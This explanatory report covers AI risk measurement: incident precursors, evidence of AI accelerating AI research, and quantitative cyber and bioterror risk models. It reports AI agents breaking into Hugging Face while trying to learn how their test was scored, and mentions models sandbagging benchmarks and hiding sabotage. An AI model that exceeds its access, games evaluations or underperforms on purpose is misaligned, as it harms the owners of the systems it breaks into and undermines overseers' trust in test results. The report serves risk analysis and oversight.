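When inspectors find a broken part at a nuclear plant before any emergency occurs, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was broken. The event generally counts as a precursor if that increase is at least one in a million. An actual emergency generally counts if the probability that it would lead to core damage reaches the same threshold, although the threshold for emergencies is higher at some plants.

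American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts screened out 141 of them, examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. An inspection identified a tenth. One of the ten was a loss of off-site power at the South Texas Project in July, which had a 4 in a million conditional probability of core damage. Most of the reports concerned faults that the public would never have heard about, and the programme depends on plants being required to file them.

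Analysts can add up these probabilities to estimate how often accidents should occur, even if none has happened yet. Twenty events at 1 in 1,000 each, over 1,000 years of reactor operation, would imply 0.02 accidents in that time, or one per 50,000 reactor-years (again with invented figures).

The weighting also shows that a simple count can mislead. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two account for about 65% of the total risk. The AIID's totals are simple counts, so a fabricated legal citation and the attack on Hugging Face each add one incident.

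To copy the nuclear programme, AI regulators would first need reports of minor failures as well as disasters. SB 53 leaves out most events until people are hurt. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports under a standard classification, with an agency to investigate incidents. Regulators would also need logs showing how long a safeguard had been off, and a measure of exposure comparable to reactor-years, perhaps hours of agent activity at a given level of access.

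The risk model is the hardest part to supply. Suppose that, after breaking into Hugging Face, the agents would have needed two further steps to cause a catastrophe. If experts could say only that each step had a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the conditional probability of catastrophe given the break-in would lie between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. An estimate that vague can't show whether the event deserved more attention than a routine fault.

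Better data would narrow the range, but AI agents also differ from pumps and generators. A pump of a given type fails at a fairly stable rate, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and one model's failure rate may not apply to the next. An agent that gets past one barrier is probably more likely to get past the next, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would understate the danger. The risk also depends on the agent's goal. METR found that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which gave them little reason to go further. To estimate the chance of catastrophe from that point, an analyst would have to know how often equally capable agents pursue goals that require going further.

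## Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

In 2026, regulators and the public learned of several intrusions by AI agents only weeks or months after they happened. Such delays matter more when models are improving quickly, and AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Suppose a dangerous ability is two years away at the current pace, and a safeguard against it takes 18 months to build. If AI doubles the pace of development, the ability arrives after one year, six months before the safeguard.

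Faster progress also makes every other measurement go out of date sooner. Hong's laboratory trial took eight months from start to publication. If models improved twice as fast, they would advance as far in those eight months as they used to in sixteen. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls the acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

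### Code, research work, tasks and overall progress

People cite four different quantities as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The first is the share of a company's new code that a model wrote. The second is the share of research led by AI, meaning work a model does from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The third is how much sooner someone finishes a given task with AI. The fourth is the speed-up of overall progress, or how much faster the models improve, and only this one directly reduces the time left to prepare.

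The first three can be very large while the fourth stays small. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work on a project ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times faster (1/(0.2 + 0.08)). A project that took 100 days would take 28, with 20 of those spent on the work AI didn't speed up. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would be only five times faster. Anthropic has run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

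The law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If AI chose better experiments, researchers might need fewer of them, and the slow part of the work would shrink too.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The number of lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to company figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Neither figure measures how much the code improved Anthropic's models.

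Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as programming. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under supervision, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" such work. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

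Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

Even if the ratings are right, the 26% can't explain a large acceleration by itself. If Claude did that part instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Making 90% of the work 2.25 times faster, however, would double the overall speed. Most of any doubling would therefore have to come from work that people still direct closely. (This treats the index's percentages as shares of the time the work took before AI, which may not be accurate.)

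The main evidence that AI speeds up tasks is what employees report. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in April. By October, users of its most capable internal model reported a gain of about twelvefold, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls. A 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite is another reason for caution, since it found that AI made software engineers less productive.

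OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Ramez Naam read OpenAI's own chart as showing that the 80% time horizon on the company's real research tasks had stayed flat. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours, however, doubled between March and October. Both could be true, because the 80% horizon depends on short tasks that agents already complete most of the time, so it can stay flat while success on longer tasks improves. An agent that fails half the time still saves a researcher effort if its mistakes are quick to spot.

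### METR's estimate of overall progress

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below twofold and it considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

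To make its own estimate, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held some fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. Their main evidence was the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

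METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress has doubled, that guess implies that without AI's help it would be roughly 1.2 times the old rate. The twelvefold gain that staff reported is compatible with a doubling because, by Amdahl's law, speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold doubles the overall speed.

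### Acceleration or substitution

A sceptic could argue that models now write the code that people used to write, but the company advances at much the same pace. The timing gives this view some support, because the acceleration in METR's data dates from October 2025, yet Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the early part of the acceleration. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a speed-up.

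Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is already obvious. He notes that Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup kept rising, from at least 1.5 times in September to 1.7 in a later system card, before METR arrived at 1.9. These figures don't independently confirm each other, though, and METR's is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic also compared the decisions that its models and human researchers made in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That suggests AI is starting to help choose the direction of research as well as carry it out.

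METR's main interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes it unlikely that AI is only replacing human effort at Anthropic, because that would leave the rate of progress unchanged. The data better fit a weaker version of the sceptic's view, in which most of what AI does replaces human effort and a smaller part makes progress faster.

The acceleration may also be confined to certain abilities. The index consists of easily checked tasks, and these are the tasks on which AI research agents can most easily tell whether a change has worked. Cunningham and colleagues expect such narrow abilities to accelerate before broader ones. Even a narrow acceleration could increase the risk of cyberattacks, because hacking also gives quick feedback.

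### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Companies are still adding researchers and chips, so faster progress need not mean that AI development has begun to drive itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if those inputs stopped growing. In their model, better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause changes by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

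return to research × research effort's response to AI capability × AI capability's response to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

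To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as the staff survey for Mythos Preview suggests, each point added about 9%. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is rising.

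The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed return to research. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one of the estimates they list, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

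Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. If software uses a chip at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed on that chip. Ideas also need testing, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster than the company can add chips to test them, computing power becomes the bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in that finding.

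*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require all these estimates. To pass, each system must help produce a successor that can then make a similar improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources, and this must continue over several generations. Nobody has published data that would show whether current models pass.

### Who can check the figures

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. The concern about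 helping competitors go faster is serious, because publishing the evidence could add to the risk that METR was trying to measure.

The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free. Cunningham works at METR, which also helped to fund the economic analysis, so the two studies are not fully independent. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome rapid progress that would alarm regulators. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

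In a review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters lack, among other things, continuous, real-time insight into model capabilities. They want AI companies to monitor research automation in a standard format, because outsiders' inferences from indirect signals would be "far less reliable". They recognise that no company wants to go first, and suggest voluntary commitments across the industry or information-sharing arranged by governments.

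They also propose that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. On Anthropic's index, AI has passed 50% if AL3 counts as substantial automation, but is only about halfway to 50% if AL4 is required.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 more specific metrics and assesses how practical and sensitive each would be. Five of them illustrate the difficulty.

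| Metric | Main weakness | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up reported by staff | Subjective | High | Low |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Time researchers spend on their own work and on directing or checking AI | Time spent is a poor guide to output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
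| AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Subjective | Low to moderate | High |
| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Some attempts go unnoticed | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

The staff surveys that METR found so weak are the easiest figures to collect and publish. Companies have more reason to withhold the figures on major decisions and sabotage, which bear most directly on loss of control. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report those figures confidentially to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. They also want companies to compare the speed-up in safety research with the speed-up in other AI research, since faster progress is less dangerous if safeguards keep pace. Anthropic has published one related figure. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the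 company used for AI research and development.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest looking for bottlenecks with a simple survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, AI that only adds research labour will probably add little too.

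## Risk models that turn test scores into estimates of harm

Suppose a new AI model solves twice as many hacking tasks as its predecessor, and its developer has to decide whether to release it. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the release would cost other people a million dollars a year or a billion. Analysts can try to estimate that cost with a risk model, which is a chain of steps from an ability to a harm, with a number or a range for each step.

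In December 2025, SaferAI published a six-step method for building such models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The team began with cyberattacks because AI is already increasing the danger from them and analysts can express most of the harm in dollars.

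### The six steps

**Choosing scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Existing lists of all three give 560 possible combinations. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have happened before and dropped implausible combinations, such as a hobbyist breaking into a well-guarded defence company.

**Splitting each scenario into factors.** For deliberate attacks, the formula is

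annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

This is the usual definition of risk with the frequency split in two, because AI may attract new criminals as well as help existing ones work faster. The team also splits the chance of success by tactic, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining access to a network or stealing data. In these models, an attack succeeds only if every included tactic succeeds.

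**Estimating baseline risk.** Next, the team estimates the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The figures come from crime statistics and past cases, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. A specialist then reviews each model. To test this review, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. He evidently catches large mistakes, but the test doesn't show that the other nine figures were accurate.

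**Choosing key risk indicators.** A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity, often a benchmark score, that analysts use to estimate risk. Murray and colleagues considered 24 cyber benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither measures persuasion, which phishing depends on.

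**Estimating the effect of AI.** Experts imagine a model that solves a particular benchmark task, and any easier one, more than 90% of the time but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate each factor, assuming attackers have full use of that model. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating each factor to benchmark score. The team's earlier pilot of this method linked Cybench to just one factor.

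Each expert estimates every factor in the model by giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. Analysts fit probability distributions to these answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws one value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a range of totals. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, so one expert's estimates about attackers are never multiplied by another's estimates of damage.

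### A worked example

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attack four companies a year, that 5% of attempts succeed and that each success costs $2 million. Experts then estimate how much a new AI model would raise each factor. (All the figures are invented.)

| Factor | Without AI | Uplift | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 1.5 | 75 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 1.4 | 7% |
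| Damage per success | $2 million | 1.2 | $2.4 million |
| Annual harm | $20 million | 5.04 | about $101 million |

The harm grows fivefold even though no factor more than doubles. An uplift trial that measured only the chance of success would give a ratio of 1.4 and leave out most of the increase in harm.

The $101 million looks much more precise than it is. Suppose the experts know each of the four inputs only to within a factor of three. If their errors are independent, some will cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty of a product grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so four inputs give twice the uncertainty of one, which is a factor of 3², or nine. The annual harm could therefore be anywhere from $11 million to $907 million. If all four errors ran in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81.

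The fivefold increase can be more reliable than either dollar figure, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI might have no effect just because that range includes the original $20 million. If the experts overestimated the number of criminal groups, they probably did so both with and without AI, and the error cancels when one total is divided by the other. This is a good reason for SaferAI to report its results mainly as multiples of the baseline.

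Greater uncertainty also raises the average harm, because the very bad outcomes are further from the middle than the very good ones. If the factor of nine marks a 95% range and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about $189 million. Two groups of experts with the same best guesses can therefore give different estimates of expected harm if one group is less sure.

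### Results for nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues modelled attackers ranging from amateurs to the best state hackers. They compared the baseline with the AI of October 2025, represented by Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and an OpenAI system's score of 12.5% on BountyBench.

| Attack | Attacker | Modelled harm with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting invoice payments by phishing | Amateur | Higher, with the largest increase |
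| Stealing data with purchased passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Criminal group of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | Criminal group of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | Criminal group of about ten | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Leading state-level hackers | Higher |
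| Sabotage of a major electricity utility | Leading state-level hackers | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top state hacking unit | Lower |

Most of these are ordinary crimes. The clearest example on a catastrophic scale is the attack on a major utility, which would cut power to about a million customers and cause billions of dollars in direct losses. Those losses exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's law but are far below the $100 billion in the MIT study.

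The modelled harm rose again when the team assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Developers have released much stronger models since October 2025, so the results for that month's AI don't reflect the models attackers could use today.

The team used logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, to calculate each factor's share of the increase. In the worked example, more frequent attempts account for log 2 / log 5.04, or 43% of the increase, and higher damage for 11%. In SaferAI's models, the factor that contributed most varied by scenario but was never the number of attempts. The AI-simulated experts who supplied estimates thought that infrastructure and the risk of arrest would still limit attackers.

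The two decreases are probably partly artefacts. The simulated experts thought that 2025 AI might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, and a narrower range can lower an average by itself. For quantities such as damage, the team used a distribution with

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $20 million, with an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at $1 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average drops to $1 million. The estimated damage has fallen by 75%, although nobody has suggested that attacks would become less harmful. Such an error can change the direction of a result as well as its size.

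### Where the experts disagreed

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give up to 50 estimates per round. There were two rounds, and between them the experts discussed their reasoning in a workshop run by superforecasters.

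The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. As the benchmark task got harder, their disagreement over quantities widened, while that over probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but a number of attackers has no upper limit. The pattern still matters for catastrophic risk, because the hardest tasks represent the most capable future models, for which governments most need an estimate.

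Some of the answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same number for every level of difficulty. The team also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when their answers were outliers. Those answers may still have been right, since agreement with the group doesn't prove accuracy.

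### AI-simulated experts

The nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, and Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. For eight of the nine scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, such as a security tester who leads simulated break-ins at large companies. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

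To test this approach, the team also gave the simulated experts the small-company ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed from the human estimates by 6% on average and by 15% at most, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together, so if three quantities are each 50% too low, the total is too low by a factor of eight. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

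Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts resembled the more cautious humans, and they reasonably justified their caution by pointing out that Cybench contains only competition puzzles. But they sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too. The humans mostly avoided this logical error.

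The team's other checks mostly measured whether the estimates were consistent, which doesn't show that they were accurate. For example, estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the two scores came from the same AI model. The five invented specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but they were all the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers. Unlike in most human Delphi studies, a second round of estimates didn't improve their answers.

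The results in seven of the nine scenarios therefore point towards more harm, but most of them rest on estimates far lower than the human experts' estimates, and neither set has been checked against real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can already help set priorities, for instance by showing which step of an attack defenders should make harder.

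### Bayesian networks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, want risk models that analysts can revise as evidence arrives, so they recommend Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. In these diagrams, each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and each arrow shows how one variable affects the probability of another. When analysts learn something about one variable, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

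One way to combine opinion with data is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose that an expert thinks 10% of AI-written phishing messages will deceive their targets, and analysts give this opinion the weight of 20 observations. A field study then finds that 30 of 100 messages succeed. The updated estimate is

(2 + 30) / (20 + 100) = 27%

In this invented example, if the analysts had given the opinion the weight of 200 observations, the result would be (20 + 30) / (200 + 100), or about 17%. The weight hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, so the choice of weight can largely determine the estimate.

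SaferAI's risk models are already simple Bayesian networks. They can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but they leave out most of the links between factors. For example, they leave out the possibility that poor testing or deliberate underperformance lowers a model's benchmark scores, which would make the harm estimates too low in every scenario. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and the harm would then be $500 million a year instead of $100 million. The expected harm would be $180 million a year. Murray and colleagues expect that a node for this problem would outweigh any other uncertainty in the model.

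Jackson and colleagues note that researchers have used Bayesian networks in other fields with little accident data, including ship collisions and chains of explosions at chemical plants. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because engineers understand how fire spreads between storage tanks, and criminals, unlike tanks, change their behaviour in response to safety measures.

The Berkeley team acknowledges that there may be too little data to fill in a large network, and that security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate the threats they report. It suggests several tests of whether a network is sound. The most demanding is to give the network only the information available before a real attack, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and see whether it would have predicted the attack. A single success would prove little, because the people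 who build the network already know what happened.

### Does splitting the question help?

Experts could instead estimate the annual harm directly. Splitting the estimate into factors helps only if the result is more accurate than their direct estimate would be. In the worked example, the four factors gave a total known to within a factor of nine. If experts could estimate the total directly to within a factor of five, their estimate would be more accurate than the one built from factors.

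Murray and colleagues list advantages and drawbacks of asking experts narrow questions. Such questions are easier to answer and to link to a benchmark. But an expert who estimates a state hacking unit's overall chance of gaining access to a network can draw on everything they know about such units, while an estimate for specific methods leaves out all the others. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer, so the combined numbers don't describe any attack that could really take place.

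Small errors also build up as the number of steps grows. If an attack has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, an expert who puts each step at 90% estimates a 35% chance of overall success instead of 60%, which lowers the estimated harm by over 40%. SaferAI reduces the problem by leaving out steps that attackers don't strictly need and by asking directly about an outcome when there is data on it.

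A stronger argument for splitting the estimate into factors is that it makes disagreements easier to resolve. If two experts put the annual harm at $10 million and $1 billion, the totals alone don't show why they differ, but their factors might show that they disagree only about the number of attackers, which they could then investigate. This helps even if the calculated total is no more accurate than a direct guess. Researchers could compare the accuracy of the two methods by choosing a quantity that is already known, such as ransomware losses in a past year, and asking some experts for the total and others for the factors.

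### Steps that are linked and defenders who respond

Multiplying the chances of success at each step is correct only if each chance is estimated for those who passed the earlier steps. Suppose that half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 50%, so multiplying across three steps gives 12.5%. The true chance of passing all three is 36.5%, because the groups that pass the first step are mostly skilled ones, which will probably pass the rest.

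SaferAI handles this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before. In the example, a careful expert would answer 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and 89% for the third, which gives the right total. That is a lot to expect of someone making dozens of estimates. The models also leave out the effect of success rates on the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues recognise that a crime that works more often will probably attract more criminals. Both problems tend to make the estimate too low.

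Leaving out how defenders respond raises the estimate of harm. Murray and colleagues don't model new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can completely bypass the developer's safeguards, though a better model would include the chance that attackers can't.

In the worked example, AI raised the chance of success from 5% to 7%. If better defences brought it back to 5%, the annual harm would still be $72 million, more than three and a half times the $20 million baseline, because more attackers would still be making more attempts and doing more damage. Defenders would have to reduce the chance of success to about 1.4% to return to the baseline. Offsetting AI's effect on individual attacks may therefore not be enough, which is a reason to model the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

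### Scenarios that nobody listed

A scenario that isn't in the model adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours familiar attacks. Experts had suggested stranger ones, including AI agents that are themselves the attackers. The team judged that these probably made up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers this event, because all of them have human attackers. The break-in shows that a kind of attack missing from the list can happen within a year. It doesn't show that the team's judgement was wrong, since there have been no reports that it caused very large losses.

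The formula works poorly for attacks that have never occurred. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the new number of attackers without a baseline, which is much harder than estimating a change. Many catastrophic scenarios have this problem. Researchers at GovAI have made estimates for two of them, an engineered epidemic and a self-spreading computer worm.

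Estimates based on a familiar scenario can also leave out rare disasters. In the worked example with AI, 42 attacks succeed each year and cost $2.4 million each. If one success in 10,000 got out of hand and did $50 billion of damage, this would happen only about once in 240 years. But it would add $5 million to the average cost of a success and triple the annual harm to more than $300 million. An expert thinking about typical ransomware could easily overlook it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme cases separately. They also think that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses will exceed a given amount to an average, because the average can be the same for frequent small losses and one enormous loss.

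*Dark Speculation*, published in November 2025, proposes a way to find more scenarios. One group of people writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. Because the groups are separate, the writers can put forward a scenario without first having to argue that it is probable. The underwriters would still have no past cases to work from, and the detail in a story may make it seem more likely than it is.

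### A precedent from nuclear power

SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers partly by pointing to nuclear power, where regulators moved from verbal descriptions of risk to quantitative ones. The best-known early quantitative assessment is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen mapped the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and multiplied the probabilities of the failures in each sequence, much as SaferAI multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

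The study's summary compared the danger of nuclear accidents with that of meteorites, and critics objected that this made the results look far more certain than they were. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and the group couldn't determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

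Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. By then, American power reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years in total. If the chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 per reactor per year, the probability of at least one in 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%. The accident made the estimate look doubtful, though one accident can't prove that it was too low.

The same accident made other parts of the study much more credible. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Regulators then made much greater use of this kind of analysis. WASH-1400 had identified important weaknesses even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable, and reviewers could find its errors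 because the team had published its working.

SaferAI hopes its models will get the same kind of scrutiny, but they will be harder to correct. Reactor analysts had failure records for valves and pumps, and later the near-miss reports that plants had to file. Murray and colleagues plan to test individual factors by registering predictions before the results of uplift trials are known. The models' overall estimates are harder to test. One model predicts substantially more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see a change of that size. But by the time they have counted the attacks, criminals will probably be using a newer AI model, and defenders will have changed their systems too.

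## Two risk estimates in detail: engineered epidemics and computer worms

SaferAI's risk models mostly describe crimes that happen every week, so analysts can start from crime statistics. Two reports from GovAI estimate rarer and larger harms. One concerns a lone attacker who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic, which nobody is known to have done. The other concerns worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Worms destroyed data around the world in 2017. Both calculations start with a hypothetical test result and end with an estimate of yearly deaths or dollar losses.

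### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers what would follow if a future AI system passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus about as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%. In the second, graduates use AI to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. He assumes the system has no added safeguards, to show developers how much safeguards would be worth.

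Righetti estimates that the annual probability of a lone attacker starting an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people, would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. He equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That figure is an average over many years, about 99 in 100 of which would have no such epidemic. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

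His model multiplies six inputs:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Laboratory success is the share of people who could make the virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of those who could also get the materials, avoid detection and release the virus. Willingness is the share who would try in a given year. Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for three groups, with 90% ranges for the world without the new AI system.

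| Input | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who could afford it | 150,000 (40,000 to 400,000) | 20 million (10 to 40 million) | 200 million (100 to 400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5% to 50%) | 1% (0.1% to 4%) | 0.1% (0.005% to 0.2%) |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
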